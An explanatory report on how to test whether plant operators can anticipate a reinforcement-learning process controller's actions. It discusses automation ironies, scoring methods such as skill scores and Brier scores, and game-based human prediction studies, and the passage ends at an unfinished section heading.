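# Testing whether operators can anticipate a learned controller's next moves

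## What does anticipating a learned controller involve?

A learned controller is a program that sets the valves, pumps or setpoints (target values for quantities such as temperature or tank level) of an industrial process. It follows a rule it acquired through training, whereas older controllers follow a rule that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives rewards for good outcomes and adjusts its choices to get more reward. Developers usually do this on a simulator of the plant so that the program doesn't make its early mistakes on real equipment.

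People still supervise these controllers. A control room operator watches the process on screens, responds to alarms, changes targets when the feedstock or product changes, and coordinates with colleagues in the plant. When the automation fails or reaches conditions it handles badly, the operator may have to run the process by hand. Takeover means both the switch to manual control and the period of manual control that follows. In a prediction test, people forecast what a controller will do, or whether it will succeed, and get a score based on how well their forecasts match what happened. A good score might mean that a person is ready to take over, or only that they are used to how the controller behaves on ordinary days.

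Learned controllers already run parts of working plants. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, describes a distillation tower in Japan where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Operators first spent six months reviewing the learned controller's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. The controller then began adjusting the valves directly, and in early 2022 it ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover. It has now been in use for more than four years. Operators can still switch it off, and the plant's alarms and automatic trips remain active. Yokogawa (2025) also reported that several learned controllers run acid gas removal at a Saudi gas plant and that manual intervention there has decreased significantly. By contrast, the AI system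 Evonik uses at its sites in Marl and Antwerp only recommends settings, and operators make the final decision.

### Why takeover is hard after long supervision

Operators who intervene less often get less practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this matters most when they need to intervene. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a process plant, the operator typically watches the automatic system and takes over in abnormal conditions, which leaves them with the rare, difficult work after the easy, frequent work has been automated.

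Operators who only watch a process lose the skills for difficult work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long time only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a novice again. When that person takes over, they have to act, wait, and then work out whether an odd result comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they often use.

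Anticipation also involves a running picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind predictions and decisions about what would come next, more than readings. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no such picture and works from minimal information.

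Watching closely does not easily solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over needs more skill than average, and that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. At one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, the Japanese tower's 840-hour run included about 3,360 rounds that no operator made.

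*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument, built on earlier studies, about computers that followed written rules. A review three decades later, *the ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Bainbridge held that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that people can follow. Learned controllers make this demand harder to meet. A controller that moves a valve every few minutes is slow enough, but its criteria are harder to follow because they lie in numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer wrote them down.

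### A stirred tank

Researchers often test learned control on a stirred tank. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the tank has a cooling jacket and holds a reaction that gives off heat. The controller moves the coolant valve to keep the temperature near its setpoint. The controller in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) receives concentration, temperature and volume readings and sets the jacket temperature and the inflow. The example from here on borrows from both papers, with invented numbers.

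Feed flows steadily into the tank, reacts, and gives off heat. The target temperature is 80 °C. Every five minutes, a learned controller receives the temperature and the concentration of unreacted feed, then opens the cooling valve one step, closes it one step, or leaves it unchanged.

In the routine state, the temperature stays within a degree or so of 80, the concentration is steady, and the controller mostly leaves the valve where it is. The controller opens the valve a step when a warm afternoon pushes the tank to 81 degrees, and closes it a step when the tank falls to 79. Anyone who watches for a week will learn this pattern.

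The off-normal state begins with a period of unusually cold feed. The tank has dropped to 74 degrees and the reaction has slowed, but feed has kept arriving, so unreacted material has built up to twice its usual concentration. The tank is now at 76 degrees and warming. The valve usually closes when the tank is below target, as it still is, but this time the controller opens it.

The heat released by such a reaction is proportional to C × exp(−E/RT), where C is the concentration of unreacted feed, T is the absolute temperature and E/R is a constant of the reaction. If E/R is 8,750 kelvin, the drop from 80 to 76 degrees cuts the reaction rate by about a quarter, but the doubled concentration doubles it. The tank therefore produces about 50% more heat than normal even though it is below its target temperature, and without early cooling it will overshoot 80 degrees. A controller whose training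 included many such build-ups would have earned reward for opening the valve early.

The controller's training may not have included some plant states. Evonik points out that historical operating data capture only a fraction of a plant's possible states, and that some have never occurred. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent".

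### Five things a person might forecast

An operator beside this tank could try to forecast several things, and could be good at one and poor at another. The simplest is the controller's next action, that is, whether the valve will open, close or hold at the next five-minute mark.

Anticipating the controller's plan over several steps, such as open, open, hold, close, is harder. The controller may not store a plan, and the sequence may emerge as the controller applies its rule to each new reading. Robotics has a definition that still fits. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines predictability as the human's ability to complete a piece of behaviour correctly after seeing its beginning. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* distinguishes predictable motion, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer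 infer the goal. The operator at the tank already knows the goal, so the task is to predict the moves from it.

An operator can also anticipate the path of the process, meaning the temperature and concentration over the next half hour. This path depends on both the chemistry and the controller. An operator can often forecast it without knowing how the valve will move, because a working controller keeps the temperature near 80 by whatever valve moves are needed.

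The operator could instead forecast whether the controller will succeed, for example whether it will bring the tank back to 80 degrees without passing 90, where an automatic trip shuts off the feed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for prioritising forecasts of success or safety over forecasts of a system's full behaviour, which are often impractical or unnecessary. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked people watching a spaceship-landing game to forecast whether each landing would succeed, rather than what the pilot would do next.

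Finally, the operator has to judge whether they need to step in. Predicting that the controller will fail is not enough to decide this. If the automatic trip will shut the feed off safely, the operator may do best to leave the valve alone. Taking over also makes things worse if the operator could do no better by hand in the time left.

To decide whether to take over, an operator mainly needs to predict the path of the process, the controller's chance of success and the need to step in. The decision depends on whether the controller will fail and whether a person can do better. To carry out the takeover, the operator needs to predict how the tank will respond to their own actions. The controller's next move no longer matters at that point because the controller has stopped acting. Predicting valve moves is useful before a takeover, when it can help the operator recognize a surprising move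 as an early warning and know what correction is already under way.

That warning can mislead, however. Suppose an operator has learned that the valve closes when the tank is cold, but at 76 degrees it opens. The operator concludes that the controller has failed, takes over and closes the valve, causing the overheating that the controller was about to prevent. Now suppose instead that the training never covered a build-up of unreacted feed, and the controller closes the valve. The operator forecasts this move correctly, sees nothing wrong and leaves the controller in charge while the tank approaches the trip.

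### Predictability belongs to a pair

Kandul and colleagues define predictability as a human's ability to foresee the output of an AI. By that definition, predictability depends on both the controller and the person. The engineer who trained the tank's controller and an operator in their first week will not predict its behaviour equally well. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise says that a robot's actions may be hard to interpret when they differ from what the person expected based on their own model of the robot.

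The mathematical definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also depends on who is forecasting. For a given set of forecasters with limited resources, a system's unpredictability is the lowest average error that any of them reaches when their forecasts are compared with what actually happens. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a forecaster who looks at that feature alone does well. Forecasting other cars requires attention to both bends and fog, and two cars show no pattern simple enough for either approach. An operator who follows only the temperature is likewise using one feature to forecast a controller that uses two.

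Familiarity is a separate concept, meaning the amount of time spent watching or working with the controller. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) separates two reasons people fail to predict a system: too few observations and randomness in the system itself. Longer exposure helps only with the first. In a plant, exposure is also mostly to routine states, so it may teach operators very little about how the controller behaves in other states. A manager at the Japanese plant said that the long review period "helped operators understand and trust the model", but the published account includes no measurement of understanding or trust, and either can grow without the other.

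The same study gives some reason to distinguish both trust and confidence from predictability. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 online workers 20 outputs of a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The workers then forecast its labels for new sentences and rated how predictable they found it. There was almost no correlation (0.05) between feeling able to predict the labels and predicting them correctly. But a more flexible statistical model, which took trust and other factors into account, linked the feeling to moderately better forecasts. In that model, people who trusted the program more forecast its labels less accurately. When the researchers added random noise to the program, forecasts got worse, but participants did not rate it as less predictable. The researchers suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive. An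 operator with years of manual experience could make a similar mistake by forecasting the move they would make themselves. However, judging a text classifier online is very different from working in a control room, and the size of these effects may not carry over.

A person can also predict without being able to explain. Kandul and colleagues note that past accuracy alone may be enough to forecast how an AI will perform, without understanding how it reaches its outputs. Explanations often come after the event, so an engineer might work out exactly why the valve opened at 76 degrees without having predicted it.

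Engineers sometimes also use "predictable" to mean mathematically regular. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train programs to follow more regular courses. For each state x, they measure the uncertainty about the next state as −Σ P(x,y) log P(x,y), where P(x,y) is the probability of moving from x to y. The entropy rate is the average of this quantity over a very long run. A low rate means that standard inference algorithms can forecast the course easily, though a person may still fail to. The tank's controller could make the same move every time it receives the same readings and still surprise anyone who ignores the concentration. Because the entropy rate is an average, a state that takes up a thousandth of the running time hardly affects it, so a controller can have a low entropy rate and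 still behave erratically in the rare states where takeovers happen.

### Two readings of a high score

Suppose an operator forecasts the next action of the tank's controller 96 times over an eight-hour shift and gets 93 right. The operator may understand the controller. If so, they have a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, that includes the concentration reading and why it matters. This model should also apply to at least some conditions the operator has never watched.

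Alternatively, the operator may have learned only what the controller usually does. The rule "open when hot, close when cold, otherwise hold" would also produce 93 correct forecasts if the three errors all fell in the quarter of an hour when the tank was cold and full of unreacted feed. An operator with a better mental model might have scored 96, but a few careless slips elsewhere in the shift would cancel that advantage. On a quiet shift, the better model would give no advantage at all. If the valve moved only ten times, someone who forecast "hold" at every mark would be right 86 times out of 96, or 90%, so a score needs to be compared with this persistence baseline.

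The two operators differ in the off-normal state, when a takeover is most likely and a wrong one does the most harm, so a score from routine operation cannot be used to tell them apart. Even the operator who understands the controller faces the problem Bainbridge described, because they may know exactly why the valve opened but may not have moved it by hand for four years.

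## How is a prediction test built and scored?

Prediction tests come mostly from research on explaining machine-learning programs to people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested testing explanations by having people predict the program's output. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and says what the program will output. The correct answer is the program's actual output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and says what would have to change for the program to give a different output.

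In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a program simulatable when people can predict how it will behave on new inputs, and researchers now often call prediction tests simulatability tests. Hase and Bansal also made the counterfactual task easier to score by editing the input themselves and having the person predict the new output. In a forward question about the stirred tank, an operator would read the temperature and concentration and predict the next valve move. In a counterfactual question, the operator would learn that the valve closed at 76 degrees with the usual concentration, then predict how it would move if the tank held twice as much unreacted feed.

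Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed these tasks as a cheaper substitute for experiments in which experts do their real work, but left open how well results on the tasks would predict results in that work. Liao, Zhang and colleagues are sceptical in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, citing a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues which found that simulation tasks are limited predictors of success in real ones.

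### The RACCER procedure

The test in *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) illustrates the standard design well. Gajcin and Dusparic used reinforcement learning to train two agents (programs that observe a situation and choose actions) to play a simple game on a five-by-five grid. The agent has to shoot a dragon, and can only do so from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls block the middle of the grid and can grow back after the agent chops them down. At each step, the agent moves one square, chops or shoots.

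The researchers recruited 153 people online and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Participants predicted the actions of two agents in a game, one that walks around walls to keep its costs down and one that chops through them to save time. They first read the rules and answered questions about them. They then saw 10 states of the game, each with the action one of the agents chose. Each state came with two altered versions as explanations, one in which the agent would have chopped and one in which it would have shot. One group got versions made by RACCER, the researchers' new method, and the other got versions made by an older method. Participants then saw 10 more states without explanations and predicted the agent's action in each. They repeated the whole procedure for the other agent.

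The prediction score was the percentage of correct forecasts. The RACCER group scored 76.19% and the other group 70.94%, a statistically significant difference. Participants also had to say which of two agents they would choose to keep costs low, and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group was no better at choosing agents. It was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%.

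### Exposure and test states

Exposure, the period in which people watch an agent before the test, is usually short. RACCER's participants saw 10 states per agent, and Hase and Bansal's saw 16 examples. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) had people watch three full board games before forecasting any moves. But the operators at the Japanese distillation tower reviewed their controller's recommendations for six months. Researchers testing plant operators would need to record what each person has seen, because a state that is new to one operator may be routine for another.

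Researchers also have to decide whether people can look back at what they saw. Hase and Bansal did not allow it, and some of their participants found it hard to remember what they had learned. Koujalgi and colleagues let people rewind the game. Control rooms have trend displays that show the last few hours, so a test from memory could underrate an operator who would normally check the trend.

The choice of test states strongly affects the score. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) note in *GANterfactual-RL* that trained agents use some actions much more often than others. Gajcin and Dusparic, who modelled their study on that paper's study of Pacman agents, ran into this problem when they picked states with an algorithm that looks for the most informative moments of play. In most of these states the right action was to shoot, so a participant could have scored well by answering "shoot" every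 time. Gajcin and Dusparic changed the algorithm to pick a more varied set of 20 states, then split these at random into 10 for exposure and 10 for the test. A good score therefore shows that people could apply what they learned to new states from the same pool. It is only weak evidence that they could predict the agent in a state unlike any in the pool, such as a fault.

People can also score well by answering the question themselves instead of predicting the program's answer. Hase and Bansal tested programs that classify film reviews and predict incomes, and a participant who simply judged whether a review was positive would often have matched the program. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of cases that the program got right and wrong, and told participants so. Operators may similarly forecast the move they would make by hand, so a balanced test would include equal numbers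 of states where the controller follows normal manual practice and states where it departs from it.

The explanations must not reveal the test answers. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same cases for the explanations and the test. Many explanations show the program's output or make it obvious, so participants in such a study may only need to read the answer from the explanation.

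### What to ask

The most common question is what the agent will do next. Researchers need a list of possible answers that participants understand, which sometimes means changing the agent. Huber and colleagues removed four of Pacman's joystick actions, such as "up and right", because their effect depends on the situation and is hard to explain. Longer lists also lower the score that people get by guessing. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked which of four parts of a map an agent would attack, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. Koujalgi and colleagues asked which of 36 squares an agent would take, which lowers that figure to about 3%.

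Some tests let people answer "I don't know". In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), people watched 10-second clips of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II and chose a description of its next action. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong answer earned none. Someone who answered "I don't know" to all eight questions would get 8 points out of 16. The group that received no explanations averaged 8.53. Without the points for "I don't know", their average was 8.47, so they got about four of the eight questions right and rarely chose "I don't know".

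Researchers can also ask people to forecast whether the controller will succeed, as Kandul and colleagues did with spaceship landings. For the tank, they might ask whether the temperature will stay below the 90-degree trip for the next hour. That question is closer to what an operator has to decide, but it has the same weakness as a question about the next action. If the controller succeeds in 19 cases out of 20, someone who always forecasts success is right 95% of the time.

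Another option is to show people several clips and have them pick the one that shows the agent. For the tank, these might be two half-hour temperature and valve trends that start from the same state, one from the learned controller and one from an older controller. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is an easier task, because people may recognize a controller's style without being able to forecast its moves. Its difficulty also depends heavily on how different the clips are. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, asked about an agent's aims instead. Their agents drove on a simulated highway and earned rewards for speed, for changing lanes and for staying in the right-hand lane, and participants ranked these by how much weight an agent gave each. An operator could similarly say whether the tank's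 controller puts more weight on holding the temperature or on saving coolant, but might answer correctly and still fail to predict the next valve move.

A correct forecast does not show why the person made it. *Micro-entries* (2020) recommends adding a confidence rating and a written explanation to each forecast. At the tank, "it will open because the tank is warming" and "it will open because unreacted feed has built up" would score the same, but only the operator who gave the second reason has noticed the concentration.

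### Replay or live running

Most tests use recordings or saved states, which let researchers choose the cases and give everyone the same ones. Hase and Bansal gave everyone the same cases so that easier cases could not explain a difference between groups. But the results then depend on a small number of cases.

In a live test, people forecast while the process runs. This is closer to an operator's work because they have to keep track of the process and answer in the time available. Anderson and colleagues gave participants 12 minutes for their first forecast and 8 minutes for each later one, which is longer than the 5 minutes between the tank controller's decisions. But an operator who has to forecast every five minutes probably watches the tank more closely than one who is only supervising, so a live test may improve the awareness it is meant to measure. And if the operator takes over, the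 controller's next move never happens, so there is nothing to compare the forecast with unless a copy of the controller keeps running on a simulator. Researchers who study plant operators often pause the simulation and hide the displays while they ask questions, a method known as a freeze probe.

### Feedback, payment and comparison groups

Showing people the right answer after each forecast gives them more exposure to the controller during the test. Anderson and colleagues showed the answer after each of their 14 questions. They found no sign that people improved during the test, and accuracy depended much more on the situation. But 14 questions about varied situations leave little room for learning, and an operator who got feedback on hundreds of valve moves might well improve. Researchers who want to measure what an operator already knows should withhold the answers until the end. If they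 want to measure learning, they can give feedback and report early and late forecasts separately.

Researchers usually pay participants the same amount however well they do. Anderson and colleagues and Koujalgi and colleagues both paid $20 for a two-hour session. Koujalgi and colleagues noted that their participants may not have tried very hard because their pay did not depend on performance. Paying for each correct answer would encourage effort, but it would also encourage people to give the most common answer. Someone who always forecast "hold" at the tank would earn nearly the maximum.

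The choice of comparison group determines what a score can show. RACCER compared two kinds of explanation and had no group without explanations, so its results cannot show whether either kind helped. Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people evenly among four groups, one of which only watched the game. Other researchers test the same people before and after an explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent they knew nothing about, predicted its next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. Hase and Bansal used the same test cases before and after the explanations. In their forward test, participants received the explanations while going back over the same 16 examples, so the second look could account for some of any improvement. A group that went back over the examples without explanations would show how much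 improvement came from the second look alone.

For a plant, one useful comparison group would be experienced operators who have never seen the learned controller and would have to predict its moves from their knowledge of the process alone. If they scored as well as operators who had worked with the controller for a year, the second group would have learned little from that year that the test could detect.

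### Two operators who are both right 90% of the time

Suppose a test covers 200 decisions by the tank's controller. The valve holds 180 times, opens 12 times and closes 8 times. An operator who forecasts "hold" every time is right 180 times, or 90%. A second operator correctly forecasts 165 holds, 9 openings and 6 closings. This operator also scores 90%, but anticipated 15 of the 20 openings and closings that the first operator missed.

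The persistence baseline here is the first operator's 90%. A skill score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score a person has closed:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An operator with 95% accuracy would have a skill of (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5. Both operators in the example have a skill of zero because their 90% accuracy only matches the baseline. The skill score cannot distinguish between them because it is calculated from overall accuracy, which is the same for both.

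The average accuracy per action does distinguish the two operators. It is the equally weighted average of the percentages of holds, openings and closings that a person forecast correctly. The operator who always forecasts "hold" scores (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 33%, and the watchful operator scores (92 + 75 + 75) / 3, or 81%.

| | Always forecasts "hold" | Watchful operator |
|---|---|---|
| Holds forecast correctly | 180 of 180 | 165 of 180 |
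| Openings forecast correctly | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Closings forecast correctly | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Skill against the persistence baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Moves forecast correctly | 0% | 75% |
| Average accuracy per action | 33% | 81% |

The watchful operator also made 15 false alarms, forecasting a move when the valve held. If this operator forecast "hold" for the five moves they missed, they forecast 30 moves, half of which never happened. The average accuracy per action barely reflects these false alarms. An operator who forecast all 20 moves correctly but only 90 of the 180 holds would average 83%, slightly better than the watchful operator, despite making 90 false alarms. A fair report therefore also gives the number of false alarms.

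Rare actions also make the average unstable. One more correct closing raises it by about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for one more correct hold. With 6 closings right out of 8, a 95% confidence interval for the operator's true accuracy on closings runs from about 41% to 93%. Researchers can collect more predictions of rare actions by running a longer test or by choosing more states in which the controller opens or closes the valve. If they choose states this way, they should tell participants, who would otherwise expect the valve to hold as often as it does in the plant.

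### Near misses and continuous actions

Marking each forecast right or wrong works badly when there are many possible answers. Koujalgi and colleagues asked 86 students to forecast four moves in a board game. Ten got the first move right, 3 the second and 3 the third, while 80 got the fourth. A question cannot show which explanations work better when nearly everyone gets it wrong or nearly everyone gets it right.

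The researchers therefore tried giving partial credit based on the agent's own estimates of how good each move was. Loss in value is the estimated value of the agent's move minus the estimated value of the move the person predicted. Loss in rank is the number of places between the two moves in the agent's ranking. In the first and second questions, someone who chose the agent's second-best square lost one place in rank. The loss in value was 0.011 in the first question and 0.043 in the second, because the agent's estimates for its top two squares were much closer in the first.

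Partial credit made only a small difference. With right-or-wrong marking, the researchers found no significant differences among their eight groups, and with loss in rank they found one. They found none when they applied loss in rank to the data from Anderson and colleagues' study. The method also needs a controller that calculates a value for every possible action, and some controllers output only the chosen action. The values may be wrong, too. Anderson and colleagues found that their agent predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it attacked enemies, although it appeared to hit friendly units only when it had no other option. In an off-normal state, a controller's values may be badly wrong, and partial credit would then reward people for coming close to a mistaken ranking.

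Some controllers choose a continuous quantity, such as the temperature of the cooling jacket, and hardly anyone will forecast it exactly. The usual solution is to count a forecast as correct if it falls within a tolerance band. If the band is two degrees either way, a forecast of 41 is correct when the controller chooses 42.5. But if the controller normally changes the jacket temperature by less than one degree at a time, the persistence baseline, which always forecasts "no change", will score close to 100%.

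Koujalgi and colleagues point out that actions can count as similar because they look alike or because they lead to similar results. A tolerance band can use either kind of similarity. Researchers could accept any jacket temperature within half a degree of the controller's choice, or any that would leave the tank, half an hour later, within half a degree of the temperature the controller's choice would produce. The second rule is harder to apply because it requires a simulation, but it better matches what an operator cares about. Researchers can also skip the band and compare the operator's average error with that of a simple forecast. If the operator misses by 0.6 degrees on average and a forecast of no change misses by 0.8, the operator's skill is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25.

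### How far ahead

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a person has to forecast. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that forecasts what people and other programs will do, and tests it in two ways. In single-step prediction, the program sees everything up to the present and forecasts the next action. In multi-step prediction, it forecasts the next action and up to ten more without seeing what happens in between.

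Forecasting several steps is much harder for people too. If an operator is right 90% of the time at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of getting six steps in a row right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The operator also needs to forecast the process, because the controller's fourth move depends on how the tank responds to the first three. If the operator forecasts that the valve will open in 15 minutes and it opens in 10, step-by-step marking counts two errors, a missed opening and a false alarm, although the operator anticipated the move. Researchers can avoid this by allowing one step either way, as long as they apply the same allowance when they calculate the baseline.

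### Probabilities and confidence

An operator who is nearly sure that the valve will hold and one who thinks it might well open could both answer "hold". Researchers can separate them by asking for the probability of each action. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far these probabilities were from what happened:

B = Σ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the operator gave to action k, and oₖ is 1 if that action happened and 0 if it did not. The sum covers all three actions, and the score for a test is the average over all forecasts. Zero is a perfect score, and 2 is the worst. Suppose an operator gives 10% to opening, 85% to holding and 5% to closing. If the valve holds, the score is 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05², or 0.035. If it opens, the score is 0.90² + 0.85² + 0.05², or about 1.54.

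Over the 200 decisions, an operator who is always 100% sure of "hold" scores 0 on 180 of them and 2 on the other 20, for an average of 0.20. Someone who knows only how often each action occurs could do slightly better by always giving 6% to opening, 90% to holding and 4% to closing, which averages 0.185. If the watchful operator splits the probability evenly between the expected move and "hold" in the 30 cases where they expected a move, and gives 97% to "hold" and 1.5% to each move in the other 170, their average is 0.124. Relative to the 0.185 baseline, their skill score is 1 − 0.124/0.185, or about 0.33, compared with zero when the skill score was based on plain accuracy.

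The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the valve will move, the score can be the squared error for "yes" alone. If the true chance of "yes" is q and a person states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so the best strategy is to state the probability they believe. This makes the Brier score a better basis for payment than the number of correct answers.

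People who give only one answer can still get a Brier score if the researchers assign the probabilities. Jha and colleagues do this for the simple programs their forecaster uses to explain behaviour. They assign a probability of 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divide ε, a small allowance for error, equally among the other actions. Assigning probabilities this way puts everyone's answers on the same scale but doesn't measure how sure each person was.

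Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and how often they are right. The watchful operator is well calibrated, because half of the moves they gave a 50% chance happened, and so did 165 of the 170 holds they gave 97%. But someone who gives "hold" a 90% chance every time is also perfectly calibrated, without ever warning of a change. Calibration is useful only together with a measure of whether the person's probabilities change when the controller is about to do something different.

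Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. In the test described in *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), people forecast how an image classifier would label eight images, four of each kind, and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. Such ratings can show whether people are more often right when they feel surer, but not whether someone is overconfident, because a rating of 5 does not correspond to any particular percentage. Eight forecasts would also be too few. Ratings of the controller as a whole cannot replace confidence ratings for each forecast, since such overall ratings were a poor guide to accuracy in Schuff and colleagues' study.

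### Routine and off-normal states

An operator can score well overall and still predict poorly in off-normal states. Suppose 20 of the 200 decisions come from the off-normal period of cold feed. One operator predicts 176 of the 180 routine decisions correctly but only 4 of the 20 off-normal ones. Another predicts 162 routine and 18 off-normal decisions correctly. Both are 90% accurate overall, but on the off-normal decisions the first is 20% accurate and the second is 90% accurate.

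Routine and off-normal states also need separate baselines. Always forecasting "hold" would be right in 172 of the 180 routine decisions but only 8 of the 20 off-normal ones. Against these baselines, the operator with 176 routine decisions right has a skill of 0.5 in routine states and −0.33 in off-normal states, where always forecasting "hold" would have been more accurate. The operator with 18 off-normal decisions right has a skill of −1.25 in routine states, because they forecast too many moves, and 0.83 in off-normal states.

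Madumal and colleagues also reported separate scores for familiar behaviour and behaviour that was new to the participants, with four questions on each. Participants could work out the new behaviour by combining explanations they had already seen, so these questions were easier than ones about a real plant fault might be. Off-normal states are rare, and researchers usually have to create them on a simulator, so it is hard to produce many questions about them. If a test has only 20 such questions, each answer changes an operator's off-normal accuracy by five percentage points.

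## How accurately do people forecast a learned agent?

People forecast some of a learned agent's decisions well but do worse than guessing on others. The two experiments that cover this question most fully used games. People forecast whether an agent would succeed in one experiment and what it would do next in the other.

### Will the spaceship land?

Kandul and colleagues ran their experiment in Zurich in June 2022 with 119 students. In the game, a player fires a main engine and side engines to land a spaceship between two flags before time runs out. The students first played 30 rounds themselves and saw how each one ended. Only 10.5% of their attempts succeeded, and most students never landed successfully.

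The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by an agent trained with reinforcement learning and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50 and 75% of the way through, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. The students got no feedback on their guesses. The researchers drew one landing from each set of 20 and paid students 8 Swiss francs for each of the two they had guessed correctly. Only one of the two groups of students knew whether the agent or the human was flying.

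The researchers arranged the recordings so that the agent and the human succeeded equally often, but the two flew differently. The agent tended to steer outside the flags first and then slide along the ground into the space between them. People usually tried to steady the ship in the middle and then bring it down.

Because 60% of the landings succeeded, students' overall accuracy for the agent when they knew who was flying was 0.6 × 61.6 + 0.4 × 54.2, or about 58.6%. The last column of the table applies the same weights to each row.

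| Pilot | Successful landings forecast correctly | Failed landings forecast correctly | All landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, students knew | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Human, students knew | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Agent, students did not know | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| Human, students did not know | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |

The students did better than a coin toss with both pilots. But always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students were right about the agent. Measured against that baseline, the students who knew who was flying had a skill of −0.03 for the agent and 0.21 for the human. No student gave the same answer every time, and without feedback they could not have learned the success rate of the landings from the test.

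However, someone who always guessed "success" would never predict a crash, whereas the students did notice some warning signs. They forecast success for 61.6% of the agent's successful landings and 45.8% of its failed ones, a gap of about 16 percentage points. The gap was about 36 points for the human pilot, so the students were much better at telling good landings from bad ones when a person was flying.

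These figures give a rough idea of what would happen if the students supervised the agent and took over whenever they forecast a failure. In 100 landings they would take over about 45 times, 22 times when the agent was going to fail and 23 times when it was going to succeed. If they then landed at their practice success rate of 10.5%, the number of successful landings would fall from 60 to about 42, so people who forecast and fly this poorly would do better to leave the agent alone. The 42 is only an illustration, because a real takeover would start partway down, which could be easier or harder than starting from the top.

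Kandul and colleagues think the agent was harder to forecast because it flew in an unfamiliar way. Their results support this, since the gap in forecast accuracy between the agent and the human was similar whether or not students knew which one was flying. The students judged only one agent, though, and an agent that flew more like a person might have been easier to forecast.

### How well people judge their own forecasts

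After the test, the students estimated how many of their 20 forecasts they had got right for each pilot, and earned a bonus if they came within one of the true number. Their estimates for the agent and the human were nearly the same, although they had done 8 to 10 percentage points better with the human. The estimates were close to the truth for the agent and slightly too low for the human, so the students were not overconfident in general, but they did not notice that the agent was harder to forecast. An experienced operator who can tell when a colleague is getting into difficulty might similarly assume that they would notice when a learned controller is in difficulty.

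Students who landed more often during practice did not forecast either the agent or the human any better, but they thought they had. For each extra 10 percentage points of landing success, their estimate of how well they had forecast was about 2 points higher. This is a worrying result for plants, where people might reasonably expect the best manual operators to be the best supervisors of a controller. But most of the students could not land at all, so the comparison is mainly between complete beginners and slightly better ones. It provides little evidence about people who have run a process for years.

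Experience did seem to help in a study of road traffic. For *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020), 72 people watched clips of vehicles and forecast whether each would move left, move right or stay in its lane. They did poorly overall, but people with more than two years of driving experience did best and people without a licence did worst. Experience may have helped because the drivers in the clips behaved much as the experienced viewers would have. This cannot fully explain why the studies differ, because landing skill did not help the students forecast the human pilot either.

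### Which target will the agent attack?

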